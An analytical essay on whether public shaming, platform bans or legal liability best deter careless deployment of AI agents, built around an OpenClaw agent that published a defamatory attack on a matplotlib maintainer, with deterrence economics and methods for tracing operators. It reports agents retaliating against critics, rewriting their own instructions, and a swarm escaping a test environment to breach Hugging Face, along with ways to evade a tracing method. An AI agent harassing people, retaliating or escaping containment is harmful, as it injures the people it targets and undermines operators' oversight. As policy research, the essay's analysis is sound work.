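# Public Shaming, Platform Bans and Legal Liability as Deterrents to Careless AI Agent Deployment

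## Unsupervised agents on shared platforms and the people who release them

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model, the kind of model behind chatbots, to act online over many steps without waiting for a person. It can submit code, edit an encyclopedia, post to a forum or send email, then read the response and continue. Its operator is the person or organisation that sets it running and can stop it. Agents now act on shared platforms such as GitHub, Wikipedia and Reddit, whose users never chose to deal with them. If an agent floods a project with poor code or publishes falsehoods about someone, those users suffer the harm, and the operator may not notice for days.

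People can publicly criticise an operator who releases an agent carelessly, platforms can ban the agent, and courts can make the operator pay damages. Which of these best discourages careless releases became a practical question in early 2026, when software for running an agent at home became free and popular.

### Running an agent from home

The best-known software of this kind is OpenClaw. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published it in November 2025, and it took its present name in January 2026. OpenClaw is free and has no language model of its own, so the user picks one, either commercial or free to download. OpenClaw then connects the model to messaging apps, files, a long-term memory and the computer's command line. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) has one of the clearest available descriptions of how this works. It reports on a two-week study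 in which twenty researchers tried to make six OpenClaw agents misbehave.

A handful of text files hold the agent's configuration. One of them, SOUL.md, describes the agent's personality in ordinary English, and OpenClaw feeds it to the model at every turn. The agent can edit all of these files, including its own instructions, so the personality its operator wrote may have changed a few weeks later. Two kinds of timer let the agent act when nobody has written to it. A "heartbeat" wakes it every 30 minutes by default to go through a checklist, and "cron jobs" start particular tasks at set times. An agent with an email address and a GitHub account can therefore interact with strangers at any hour.

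Many people released agents at once. Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum meant only for agents, opened on 28 January 2026, and Shapira and colleagues put registrations in its first weeks at 2.6 million. Humans turned out to be behind much of what appeared there.

### The MJ Rathbun case

Someone created a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun on 31 January 2026, according to Longterm Wiki's *OpenClaw Matplotlib Incident (2026)* (2026), a timeline compiled while events were still unfolding. The agent behind it signed itself MJ Rathbun, after a zoologist who specialised in crabs, and looked for small bugs to fix in scientific software. On 10 February it proposed a change to matplotlib, the standard charting library for Python, that replaced one function with a faster equivalent in three files. NDTV's *AI bot tries to publicly shame developer after its code gets rejected* reported that the agent's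 own benchmarks showed a speed gain of roughly 36%.

Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, closed the proposal. The project was struggling with a surge of low-quality contributions from coding agents, and it required a human who understood the change to vouch for any new code. It had also set this task aside for people learning how to contribute. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the first instalment of his account on his blog, The Shamblog, Shambaugh described closing the proposal as routine.

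The agent responded by publishing an attack on Shambaugh on 11 February, some 30 to 40 minutes after the closure by the wiki's timeline. The post ran to about 1,100 words and was titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". The agent had gone through Shambaugh's contributions, found speed improvements of his own, and used them to accuse him of hypocrisy. The post attributed the rejection to insecurity and a wish to protect his "little fiefdom", and called it discrimination. It also presented invented details as fact and included personal information from elsewhere on the web. The agent then linked to the post in a comment on the closed proposal, writing, "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib." The software developer Simon Willison (2026) copied the comment onto his blog.

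The agent published two more posts that day. In the first, *Two Hours of War* (crabby-rathbun, 2026), it planned to watch whether Shambaugh responded, perhaps appeal to other maintainers, keep contributing, and document "future incidents" to build a case for the rights of AI contributors. The second was an apology, which survives as a copy in Longterm Wiki's *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned* (2026). The agent wrote that it had "crossed a line" and been "personal and unfair", acknowledged that maintainers set limits for good reasons, and promised to read a project's policies before contributing.

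According to Shambaugh, the attack stayed online after the apology, and the agent kept submitting code to other projects and blogging about it. The third instalment of The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* reconstructs the account's activity using a method a reader sent Shambaugh. The agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and published the attack 8 hours into that 59-hour run.

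By then the story had reached the top of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. Shambaugh had asked whoever ran the agent to contact him, anonymously if they preferred, and six days after the attack the operator did. Shambaugh quoted their account at length in his fourth instalment, archived in the AI Incident Database as *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on a virtual machine, isolated from the operator's personal data, and switched between models from several companies so that no one company could see everything it did. The operator had told it to schedule its own reminders to look for projects, propose changes and answer comments. It was also told to keep a blog, so that the operator could follow its work without having to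 field messages.

Supervision consisted of "five to ten word replies" such as "what code did you fix?" and "respond how you want". When the agent reported a comment on its work, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it went up, and described only one reaction to the agent's reports of bad feedback, which was to tell it "you should act more professional". The operator did not explain why the agent kept running for six more days.

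The operator also handed over the personality file. It opens with "You're not a chatbot. You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" and later includes "Have strong opinions", "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech". The section headed "The Only Real Rule" contains "Don't be an asshole" and a ban on leaking private information. Shambaugh found the file strikingly tame. It has no instruction to harm anyone and none of the elaborate trickery normally needed to get a model past its safety training.

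Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down and asked GitHub to leave the account in place as a public record. By the time he published the fourth instalment, the account had gone inactive.

### Who wrote the attack, and who is to blame

Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack on him without instruction or review, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that there was no agent, only a human pretending to be one. These are the target's own estimates, but he gave reasons for each.

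As evidence that the agent had acted alone, Shambaugh pointed to its unbroken activity and to how quickly it published long, researched posts with factual errors typical of a language model. The operator's own post reads quite differently, with misspellings, a wandering argument and a different kind of apostrophe, as if typed in a word processor. The apology and the lack of further attacks also fit poorly with someone out to cause trouble. However, the operator is anonymous and could have made up the whole account, including the personality file. They could have messaged the agent at any point in the 59 hours, and the excitement around OpenClaw gave them a motive to pretend that it had acted alone. On the 5% possibility that a human had posed as the agent, Shambaugh noted that nothing like this had happened before, and cited a Tsinghua University estimate that humans posing as bots produced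 54% of the activity on Moltbook.

The activity record is the best of this evidence because it does not depend on the operator's word. But it shows only that software was running day and night, and a person could still have typed one instruction eight hours in. Willison similarly said that an OpenClaw agent might well do this unprompted, but that it is trivial to prompt one into doing it.

In laboratory work by Shapira and colleagues, agents very rarely used timers to pursue goals on their own and kept asking their owners for instructions, even when told to act independently. This may have been partly because scheduled tasks often failed to run. The finding appears to support the sceptics, but the MJ Rathbun operator had told the agent in advance what to schedule for itself and had answered its requests for guidance by telling it not to ask, which would overcome this tendency. If the operator's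 account is true, the agent was reporting back, and the operator had the opportunity to check its replies.

Shambaugh thinks it makes little difference to the public which version is true, since easy, untraceable harassment is a threat either way. But it matters a good deal for blame. If the operator ordered the attack, or if there was no agent, then one person harassed another, with or without a new tool. If the agent acted alone, nobody intended the attack, and the operator is at fault for how they set up the agent and then left it unsupervised. Shambaugh considers two ways the agent could have come to act alone. The operator may have written the combative lines in its personality file, which would have made some kind of outburst predictable. Or the agent may have added them while editing its own file, possibly influenced by what it had read on Moltbook; the operator claimed not to know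 when "Don't stand down" was added. Shambaugh suspects a mixture of the two. The second possibility makes this attack harder to foresee, but it hardly excuses an operator who let an agent rewrite its own personality and didn't check the result.

Careless deployment means releasing an agent without the supervision that would prevent foreseeable harm to others, but without intending that harm. A careless operator could often have prevented the harm with little effort, in this case by reading a blog post before it went up. A malicious operator wants the harm and can be expected to plan around any sanction. The distinction can blur over time. The operator knew something had gone wrong once the agent reported the bad feedback, so the six days that followed look more like indifference than inattention. Shambaugh guessed that the operator had become too interested in the experiment to stop it.

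Shapira and colleagues distinguish the provider, which trains the model and builds in its general limits, from the owner, who writes the instruction files, grants the permissions and can withdraw them. In the MJ Rathbun case, the operator used several providers so that none would see everything the agent did. The developers of OpenClaw were no better placed to intervene, because their software was already running on hundreds of thousands of personal computers and, as Shambaugh pointed out, no central actor can switch those agents off. The operator could most easily have prevented the attack, and is therefore the obvious target for a sanction.

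### Three sanctions, and what each did here

This incident was a first test of each sanction, but one case is not enough to rank them, and a fuller record is hard to find. In November 2026, the researcher J. Nathan Matias (2026) was still citing this case while asking whether anyone was collecting examples of agents used for harassment.

A social sanction is a penalty that other people impose without legal force, such as public criticism, ridicule or a place on a list of bad actors. MJ Rathbun's comment linking to the attack received 245 thumbs down and 7 up, by the Longterm Wiki's count, and maintainers locked the thread after more than 180 comments. The effect of this criticism is less clear. The agent apologised within the day, and at some point the operator gave it a five-word instruction to behave more professionally. The operator later confessed and apologised. The Decoder's *The operator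 behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quoted the apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." Criticism may have prompted the confession, but so may Shambaugh's offer of anonymity. Because the operator accepted that offer, the criticism did not attach to their real name. Shambaugh had found some clues to the operator's location and background but kept them to himself because he didn't want a witch hunt. He contrasted the operator with the news site Ars Technica, which had a reputation to protect. Ars had covered the story using AI-fabricated quotations from him; it retracted the article, and the reporter apologised publicly. Shambaugh was criticised too. The attack was itself an attempt to shame him publicly, and he worked under his own name. The Decoder reported that about a quarter of the people who commented on the dispute took the agent's side.

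In a platform ban, the people who run a platform, or a project on it, remove an account or refuse its contributions. Matplotlib's refusal kept the agent's code out of matplotlib, but it also set off the attack and left the agent free to try elsewhere. A maintainer of PySCF, a chemistry package, suggested blocking the account as well. According to the Longterm Wiki, the agent proposed closing the matplotlib change and reopening it from a different account. There is no record of GitHub banning it. The account became inactive after Shambaugh's request to the operator, and he did not say who had switched the agent off. If it was the operator, who could have done so at any time, then a polite request finally stopped the agent.

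Liability is a legal duty to pay damages or a penalty, or to obey a court order, because of harm done. Shambaugh called the post defamatory and argued for rules on operator liability and on tracing agents to their owners, but no lawsuit over it had come to light by early December 2026. No court has decided whether the post was actionable as defamation. A claim would also have needed a defendant, and the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, still lists the deployer as "Unknown" in its entry for the case, *Incident 1373* (2026).

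## How a sanction deters: certainty, size and ability to pay

Public criticism damages an operator's reputation, a ban takes away their account, and a lawsuit costs them money. To compare the three, economists calculate the expected sanction of each, which is the amount a person would pay to avoid it multiplied by the chance of suffering it. If one offender in ten pays a $1,000 fine, someone deciding whether to break the rule faces an expected sanction of $100.

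Much of the theory goes back to the economist Gary Becker, in *Crime and Punishment* (1974), an essay that first appeared in 1968. Earlier writers had explained crime by inheritance, upbringing or disenchantment with society. Becker assumed that offenders choose like everyone else, and that a person commits an offence when they expect to get more out of it than out of spending the same time and money on something else. The expected value of an offence is

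pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y)

where Y is the income from the offence, p the chance of conviction, f the punishment converted into money, and U the value the person places on a given income. Raising either p or f makes the offence less attractive. Becker meant this to cover tax evasion and traffic violations as well as robbery.

An operator saves time and money by leaving an agent unsupervised. Suppose that supervision removes the risk of harm entirely and that the operator cares only about average costs. The operator will then supervise the agent if the chance of harm, times the chance of a sanction after harm, times the size of that sanction, exceeds the cost of supervision.

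Whether deployers ought to supervise an AI agent is a separate question, and negligence law has its own formula for it. In a 1947 case about who was at fault for a barge that had broken loose and sunk, the American judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of harm (P) times the size of the loss (L). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if B is less than PL.

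Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, applies the same logic in *Liability for Accidents* (2005), which defines the best level of care as the one that minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm. Two legal rules can lead people to choose that level, provided that injurers always pay in full. Under strict liability, injurers pay for any harm they cause, however careful they were. Under negligence, they pay only if they took too little care. The rules differ in their effect on how much of the activity people do. Under negligence, an operator who takes due care owes nothing however many agents they run, so they have no reason to consider the harm their agents might still cause when deciding how many to run.

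### An illustrative calculation

Suppose supervision costs an operator $250 a month, mostly in time spent reading what the agent is about to post. Without supervision, there is a 2% chance each month that the agent does $20,000 of harm to a stranger. These numbers are illustrative. The expected harm is $400 a month, so by Hand's formula this operator should supervise.

Now suppose that 5% of such harms end in a judgment that the operator pays. Expected liability is then $20 a month, and the operator is $230 a month better off not supervising. If liability were the only sanction, the award would have to reach $250,000 for supervision to be worth its cost.

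For bans, suppose an unsupervised agent has a 10% chance each month of losing its account. This is higher than the chance of serious harm because a platform can remove an account for contributions that are merely bad. For shaming, suppose that 80% of harms become public, and that exposure costs a professional working under their own name $20,000 in lost work. An anonymous operator loses nothing because the public learns only a pseudonym.

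| Sanction | Calculation | Expected cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| Ban from an established account worth $5,000 | 10% × $5,000 | $500 |
| Shaming of a named professional | 2% × 80% × $20,000 | $320 |
| Liability for the full harm | 2% × 5% × $20,000 | $20 |
| Ban from a new account worth $10 | 10% × $10 | $1 |
| Shaming of an anonymous operator | nothing to lose | $0 |

Only the top two sanctions have an expected cost above the $250 cost of supervision. Shaming and a lawsuit would each cost a professional $20,000 here, and both follow from the same harm. Their expected costs are $320 and $20 only because shaming follows 80% of harms and a lawsuit follows 5%. At this size, either would deter once it followed more than 62.5% of harms. The deterrent effect of a ban depends mostly on the value of the account, and spending $250 on supervision is not worthwhile to protect an account worth less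 than $2,500.

The table implicitly assumes that supervision removes the whole risk of a ban. If it only halved that risk, supervising would save the owner of the $5,000 account $250 a month, exactly what it costs. The 5% figure for liability is also an average over very different people, and someone who can't be identified will almost never pay a judgment. In this example, who the operator is matters more than which sanction people use. An anonymous operator with a $10 account faces an expected sanction of little more than $1 a month from all three combined, while a named professional with an established account faces $840.

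For a sanction to deter, the operator also has to know how likely it is. A careless person may not have considered that their agent could harm anyone, or may put the monthly chance at 0.1% instead of 2%. At 0.1%, the expected penalty from any sanction that follows harm looks one-twentieth as large, and even the professional sees an expected loss of only $16 from shaming. Bans for poor contributions keep more of their deterrent effect because they happen more often and operators hear about them.

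### Certainty against size

In the calculation above, doubling the chance of a sanction has the same effect as doubling its size, but real people may respond differently. Becker showed that someone who dislikes risk responds more to the size of the sanction, while someone who enjoys risk responds more to the chance of conviction. Judges had long thought that the chance mattered more, which in Becker's model implies that offenders enjoy risk.

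Catching people is expensive, while raising a fine costs almost nothing. The model therefore also implies, uncomfortably, that if offenders were indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy would be to catch very few of them and fine those few enormous amounts.

Later evidence gives little support for relying on size in this way. In *Deterrence*, a chapter that draws on an influential 2013 review, the criminologist Daniel Nagin singles out five studies of imprisonment as convincing. One compared people facing a third "strike" under California law, which meant 25 years or more in prison, with similar people who had only one strike. Despite the much longer sentence they faced, the first group's arrest rate was only about 20% lower. Much heavier federal sentences for gun crime in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect. In Florida, offending did not fall noticeably when young people turned 18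 and became liable to adult penalties. In a survey of young men, those who reached the age for adult penalties thought jail more likely than before, but there was no convincing sign that they offended less.

A randomised trial of people who owed court fines found that the threat of imminent jail, even for a short time, was a powerful incentive to pay. Nagin concludes that extra severity has diminishing returns and that the certainty of being caught deters more than the severity of the punishment, though the penalty still has to hurt. In another review, *Deterrence*, Nagin (2013) reports that studies of increased police presence consistently find a deterrent effect. The US National Institute of Justice concludes from this work that people who see only a slim chance of being caught are not deterred even by draconian punishment.

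These studies concern police and prisons, and someone running an agent at home is a different kind of person facing much milder penalties. But two of Nagin's explanations apply well to both. One is that being caught has informal consequences, such as censure by friends and lost social standing, which may be far worse than the official penalty. An arrest can bring these on before any trial, just as a named operator can lose work through exposure before anyone sues.

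Nagin also treats certainty as a series of separate probabilities, such as apprehension and then conviction. For an agent's victim to receive a paid judgment, someone has to notice the harm, trace the operator, sue, win and collect the money. If each step succeeds 55% of the time, all five succeed only 5% of the time. Shaming requires only the first two steps and an audience. A ban usually requires only the first, since a platform can remove an account without knowing who owns it.

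### Larger awards, and operators who cannot pay them

When injurers are unlikely to have to pay, courts can increase the amount owed by those who do. Polinsky and Shavell argue in *Punitive Damages* that courts should ordinarily award damages beyond the victim's loss if, and only if, injurers have a significant chance of escaping liability. The total award should equal the harm multiplied by 1/p, where p is the chance that the injurer has to pay. At 5% the multiplier is 20, so a $20,000 harm calls for a $400,000 award. Expected liability then equals the expected harm of $400 a month. The award is more than the $250,000 needed to change the mind of the operator in the example, because the multiplier is meant to make every operator bear the full cost of the risk, whatever supervision would cost them.

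American courts cannot easily do this. *Penalizing Punitive Damages* (2010), an article highly critical of the US Supreme Court, describes a constitutional ceiling on punitive damages of ten times the compensation. In the example, that allows $200,000 on top of the original $20,000, which would bring expected liability to $220 a month, just short of the cost of supervision. A careless operator would be unlikely to face even that, because courts reserve punitive damages for egregious behaviour. The article proposes dropping that requirement and awarding punitive damages wherever wrongdoers may escape liability.

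How much a large award deters also depends on whether the defendant can pay it. A person is judgment-proof if they have too few reachable assets to pay what a court awards. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm. They can lose only $30,000, so they will take no more care than if the harm had been $30,000. In the example above, with a 5% chance of paying, that person's expected liability could never exceed $30 a month, so an award of $400,000 would deter them no more than an award of $30,000.

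In Shavell's model, people with very few assets take no care under strict liability, and above that level care rises with wealth. Negligence reduces the problem because careful people owe nothing. Suppose every victim sues and wins, and supervision lowers the monthly risk from 2% to 0.5%. Under strict liability, operators supervise only if they have more than about $16,700 to lose, because they would still have to pay for any harm that supervision failed to prevent. Under negligence, operators who supervise owe nothing, so the threshold falls to $12,500. Negligence therefore leads more operators to supervise, but not those who have almost nothing.

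The people who most need liability insurance have the least reason to buy it. If Shavell's injurer with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium would go towards losses they would never have paid. Shavell (2005) considers requiring people either to hold a minimum amount of assets before they take up an activity or to buy insurance. Somebody would have to check every operator, which is hardly possible for free software running on home computers, though a platform could ask for proof of assets or insurance before letting an agent in.

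Compulsory insurance also works only if the insurer can observe how careful the customer is. Shavell notes that an insurer can easily verify a safety device but may struggle to monitor behaviour. An insurer covering an AI agent could confirm that the software holds every post for approval, but would find it much harder to tell whether the operator reads the posts before approving them.

Larger awards can make up for injurers who escape suit, but they worsen the problem of injurers who cannot pay. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish the two and call the first group "disappearing defendants". If injurers who have money escape suit half the time, doubling the award restores their incentive to take care. Doubling it does nothing to deter those who have no money, and more people lack the assets to pay the larger award in full. An anonymous operator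 may be both hard to sue and unable to pay, and the unpaid judgments against spammers and unpaid fines for robocalls suggest that this is common enough to matter.

### Damages afterwards or rules beforehand

Liability applies only after someone has suffered harm, whereas Matplotlib's requirement that a human vouch for new code applies beforehand, so it works more like safety regulation. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) gives four grounds for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to administer.

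Knowledge is usually a reason to prefer liability, because a person who understands their own activity can choose the cheapest way to make it safe. An operator knows their agent's instructions and which accounts it can reach, and a platform may know neither. But someone trying an agent for the first time may have little idea how it might go wrong, while the people who run a large platform have seen hundreds of agents go wrong, so neither side clearly has the advantage here.

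Limited ability to pay and the chance of escaping suit both favour rules set in advance, as the example shows. Administrative cost favours liability, because courts act only after an accident, while a regulator has to check careful people as well as careless ones. On open-source projects, this checking falls to volunteers, who must read the contributions and reject the bad ones.

Shavell thought that existing law followed these four considerations fairly well, with liability handling ordinary accidents and regulation handling major hazards to health and the environment. Careless agents do not fit neatly into either group. Most of the harm they cause is about the size of an ordinary accident, but tracing it and recovering money for it is often as hard as it is with pollution. A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), models the use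 of both together, which can be needed because regulators lack knowledge and injurers can escape suit or be unable to pay. A platform rule backed by the threat of a lawsuit would combine the two.

### Stopping an agent without deterring its operator

Prison prevents some crime because people cannot commit it from a cell. Criminologists call this incapacitation, and Nagin distinguishes it from deterrence, which works through the threat of punishment. Early studies of imprisonment did not separate the two effects, so they could not show whether the threat of prison had deterred anyone.

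Bans raise the same difficulty, because a ban can succeed in removing an agent from a platform even though its operator may not mind. In the example, keeping an unsupervised agent away for a month prevents $400 of expected harm, even if the account cost only $10. But a ban closes an account and, unlike prison, doesn't hold the person. If the operator opens another account the next day, the ban prevents only about $13 of expected harm.

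A ban can therefore be worth imposing even on someone it will never deter. If a platform makes new accounts harder to get, a ban keeps the agent away for longer and is also a stronger deterrent, because the account is worth more to its owner. But project maintainers who count only blocked spam cannot tell whether operators have become more careful or have taken their agents elsewhere.

### Why the sanction has to reach the operator

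All of these calculations concern a person who can lose something, and DeBardeleben (2026) argues in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* that current agents cannot. An engineer deciding whether to hide a fault knows that doing so may damage their career, and this affects the decision. An agent has no career or professional standing. People can retrain it or switch it off, but the consequences of a bad decision fall on those people and their organisations. Liability affects the agent only indirectly, by giving whoever deployed it a reason to limit what it can do.

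In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) tried punishing agents directly in a simulated town. The town had ten agents, each with its own written personality, all running on the same version of the language model Grok. The researchers picked Grok because it had produced the most violent society in an earlier simulation. Once every simulated hour, each agent could talk, work, vote or take other actions, including four crimes: punching, intimidation, theft and arson.

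In the study designed to give punishment a fair chance, victims and witnesses could report a crime from anywhere in town. For each proven report, the offender lost points of "Influence", a score that set their pay. In five runs, the chance of proving a report matched the rate at which police in New South Wales, Australia, clear that type of crime. In another five, reports were checked against a signed record of every action. Each run lasted two simulated days.

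The agents committed 272 crimes and received 57 sanctions. One agent, Anchor, accounted for 233 of the crimes and 54 of the sanctions. Punished agents typically offended again within an hour. They also committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them, which resembles MJ Rathbun's attack on Shambaugh.

Anchor's personality file included an instruction to "manufacture productive conflict", and in its written reasoning Anchor treated being reported as more conflict, not as a penalty. The researchers suggest that a sanction may not change an agent's behaviour if the agent's instructions stay the same. An operator can change those instructions in a minute, which is a good reason to aim the sanction at the operator.

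The result is weaker than 54 out of 57 suggests. By the researchers' rough calculation, an act of intimidation earned 80 points and a proven report lost the offender 210, but victims and witnesses reported only about a third of crimes. The expected penalty was therefore about 69 points with the signed record and 34 without it. Both were less than the gain, so a perfectly calculating agent would also have carried on. The other nine agents may have responded to certainty, since they committed 11 crimes with the signed record and 28 without it. However, their instructions also told them that proof was certain when the record was signed, and that statement alone could account for the difference.

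The study had few runs, and their results varied widely. It tested one model, with one dominant offender whose instructions called for conflict. The researchers also designed the record-keeping technology they were testing, though they registered their hypotheses in advance and published every run. The simulation shows that sanctions can fail to change an agent whose instructions reward conflict, but not that agents in general ignore punishment.

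Software that blocked the four crimes before they happened necessarily reduced them to zero. Such a filter works regardless of the agent's goals, but only on actions that software can recognise as forbidden. Hyland-Wood and colleagues acknowledge that their agents could still have posted hostile messages using permitted actions, and publishing a defamatory blog post is the same kind of harm.

Others think the sanction should sometimes target the agent itself. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) compares agents to ships. Because shipowners may be abroad or hidden behind shell companies, maritime law allows a claimant to sue the vessel, which a court can have seized and sold. Similarly, a court could seize an agent's working funds or order its software "arrested". The comparison is meant for agents that earn enough to pay for their own servers and may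 outlive their owners.

For an agent like that, the proposal fills a gap, since there may be no operator left to sanction. It would achieve much less against an agent running at home. A ship is valuable enough that its owner has good reason to appear in court, so the threat works by putting pressure on the owner. A copy of free software with a few text files has almost no resale value, and its operator can set up another one the same evening.

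### When a fine becomes a price

A penalty can also make people take less care. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten Israeli daycare centres where some parents collected their children late. They had six of the centres introduce a small fine, and lateness at those six roughly doubled. It stayed high after the centres withdrew the fine.

One explanation is that parents had felt bad about keeping a teacher waiting, and the fine turned waiting into a service they could buy. Economists call it crowding out when a payment displaces a moral reason for behaving well. Another explanation is that parents had not known how the centre might react to repeated lateness, and they learned from the fine that the worst they faced was mild. Operators of AI agents could respond in either way. If a platform charged a few dollars for each rejected contribution,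 an operator who had felt uneasy about wasting volunteers' time might decide that they had paid for it.

A larger fine might have reduced lateness, but even a large penalty can amount to a low price if courts seldom impose it. In the example, a court award of $20,000 has an expected cost of only $20 a month, while the operator saves $250 of supervision.

Crowding out also depends on whether people feel guilty in the first place. Parents met the teachers they inconvenienced, while an anonymous operator may never talk to the maintainers who read their agent's code. Crowding out is a greater risk among people who already care what a community thinks of them, who are also the people shaming deters best.

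Not every sanction works like a price. Nobody can pay to stay on a platform after a permanent ban, and a finding of negligence is a public judgment that someone behaved badly. Nagin's point about the informal consequences of arrest suggests that legal penalties can strengthen social disapproval as well as replace it. Strict liability is closer to a price, because careful and careless operators both pay for the harm they cause. Economists need not see that as a fault. If operators paid for all the harm they caused, those who still ran unsupervised agents would be the ones for whom supervision cost more than the harm it prevented. The daycare fine came nowhere near covering the full harm. The experiment is a better argument against small, automatic charges than against damages or bans.

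## Finding the person behind an agent

Shaming and liability both depend on tracing the operator. A platform can ban an account without knowing who runs it, but to keep the operator out, it has to recognise them when they come back, and replacement accounts are easy to create. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) divides attribution, which means establishing who operates an agent, into two links. The first connects a harmful action to a particular agent, and the second connects that agent to a person or organisation that a court could hold responsible. In the MJ Rathbun case, the agent signed its attack, so anyone could make the first link, but nobody has publicly connected the agent to a person.

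### Who holds the evidence

The public has the least information about who is behind an agent. On a code-hosting site, people can see an account's name, its posts and when it was active. Every code change also includes a name and an email address, but whoever submits the change can enter anything in those fields.

The platform usually has a registration email and the internet address behind each visit. That address identifies the company that supplied the connection. A home broadband company or a firm that rents out servers will normally have a customer's name in its billing records, but a VPN service, which substitutes its own address for the customer's, may have no useful records.

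Most capable agents send what they read to a language model on a provider's servers and act on the reply. The provider logs the input and the reply under a customer account but can't see what the agent does next. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes how this leaves the victim unable to see which account is behind the harm, and the provider unable to tell which of its many sessions caused it.

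Even large companies can have trouble finding out who is behind an agent. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, announced that a swarm of agents had broken into part of its systems. Five days later, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), OpenAI reported that the agents were its own and had escaped from a test environment. The two companies had been investigating separately, and Chocron and colleagues point out that the attack traffic gave Hugging Face no standard way to identify OpenAI. Both companies had security staff working on the problem, which a volunteer maintainer does not have.

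When an operator uses several model providers, as the operator of the agent MJ Rathbun did, each provider receives only some of the agent's requests, so none is well placed to notice that the agent is becoming hostile. An operator who runs a free model on their own computer leaves no provider logs.

### Planting a marker for the agent to read

Chocron and colleagues propose a way to trace an agent to the model provider's customer behind it. When someone reports a harassing agent that is still answering messages, an authorised body, such as the police or the platform's abuse team, would send the agent a message containing a made-up reference code, such as RMA-7T4Q19, and note the time. It would then ask each model provider to search its logs from those few minutes for the code. The provider that finds it could warn the customer, suspend the account, or hand over the customer's details through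 the proper legal process.

In tests, this search recovered every code the researchers had planted in a conversation, as long as the operator wasn't trying to hide. Careless operators are therefore the easiest to trace, because they have rarely thought to disguise what their agent reads.

Operators who expect to be traced can use software to reword every message before the provider receives it. To counter this, the researchers worked several traits into the conversation, such as a mood or a habit of speech, and had the provider search for the combination. With five traits planted and any three enough for a match, the search caught 96% of marked conversations when the messages were unaltered and 83% when software reworded them. It also wrongly matched 1.5% of unmarked conversations, which would be about 150 if 10,000 were under way at the time. The method therefore gives staff a list of suspects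 to review rather than proof. Detection fell to 19% when the software knew every trait that might be used and rewrote any it found.

Switching between providers would not hide an agent from this method, because whichever one handled the reply would have the marker in its logs. But every provider would have to cooperate, and the agent would have to still be running. The method could have worked on MJ Rathbun, which went on commenting for days after the attack, but not on an agent whose operator shut it down within the hour. The search also ends at an account, which may have no real name attached. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that some model services accept cryptocurrency.

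### Unmasking an operator in court

A victim in the United States can sue the person behind an agent without knowing their name. The victim sues "John Doe" and asks the judge for permission to send subpoenas, which are legal demands for evidence, before the case properly begins. The platform usually provides an email address and some IP addresses, so the victim sends another subpoena to the broadband or hosting company that those IP addresses belong to. If that company has a customer's name, the victim can replace "John Doe" with it.

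The First Amendment protects anonymous speech, so courts generally want more than an accusation before they unmask someone. Many follow one of two state decisions. In *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001), a software company wanted the names of people who had criticised it on a Yahoo message board. The New Jersey appeals court required a plaintiff to try to notify the poster (for instance, on the same board), identify the exact statements, and produce evidence for every element of the claim. The judge then weighs the strength of the case and the need for the name against the poster's right to speak anonymously. Dendrite failed to unmask one of its critics because it could not show that his posts had harmed it.

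The Delaware Supreme Court simplified this in *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), a town councilman's suit over anonymous blog comments. It kept the duty to notify the poster but dropped the separate weighing of interests. Plaintiffs must produce enough evidence to survive summary judgment, the stage at which a judge throws out claims that no reasonable jury could accept. They don't have to prove the poster's state of mind, because that is so hard to do without knowing who the poster is. The councilman lost too, since the court thought no reasonable reader would have taken the comments as statements of fact.

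The exception for state of mind would help the victim of an agent, who has no way of knowing whether a human read the post before it went up. The victim could still find the rest of the test difficult to meet. Much of the attack on Shambaugh was insult and opinion, which would probably not justify unmasking anyone, though the invented details might. Agents also complicate the weighing of interests in *Dendrite*. An operator who never read a post has a weaker claim that it was their speech. However, that operator may also turn out not to be liable after being unmasked, and a court can't restore their anonymity.

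Chocron and colleagues think existing methods can solve individual cases, and that the difficulty is the number of cases agents will create. That may be true for police and large companies. But someone paying their own lawyer could struggle with even one case, particularly if the trail leads to a VPN or a foreign host, or if the records have expired.

English courts can order anyone mixed up in another person's wrongdoing, even innocently, to identify the wrongdoer. This is called a Norwich Pharmacal order, after a drug company that knew someone was importing a chemical it had patented, but not who. Customs had the importers' names, and in 1973 the House of Lords ordered it to disclose them. A victim can apply directly against the platform without first suing an unknown person, but must show an arguable case and a real need for the information, which is generally less demanding than *Cahill*.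 Judges also consider privacy and free expression, and in 2007 one refused to unmask football fans whose posts about the running of Sheffield Wednesday were merely abusive or trivial. The applicant normally pays the platform's costs, and an English order may be hard to enforce against a platform based abroad.

### South Korea's real-name rule

South Korea tried having websites identify people in advance. From July 2007, the largest sites had to verify users' identities before letting them post, and in 2009 the government extended the rule to all sites with more than 100,000 visitors a day. People usually proved their identity with their resident registration number, which every citizen has. They could then post under a nickname, so the site knew who they were but the public didn't.

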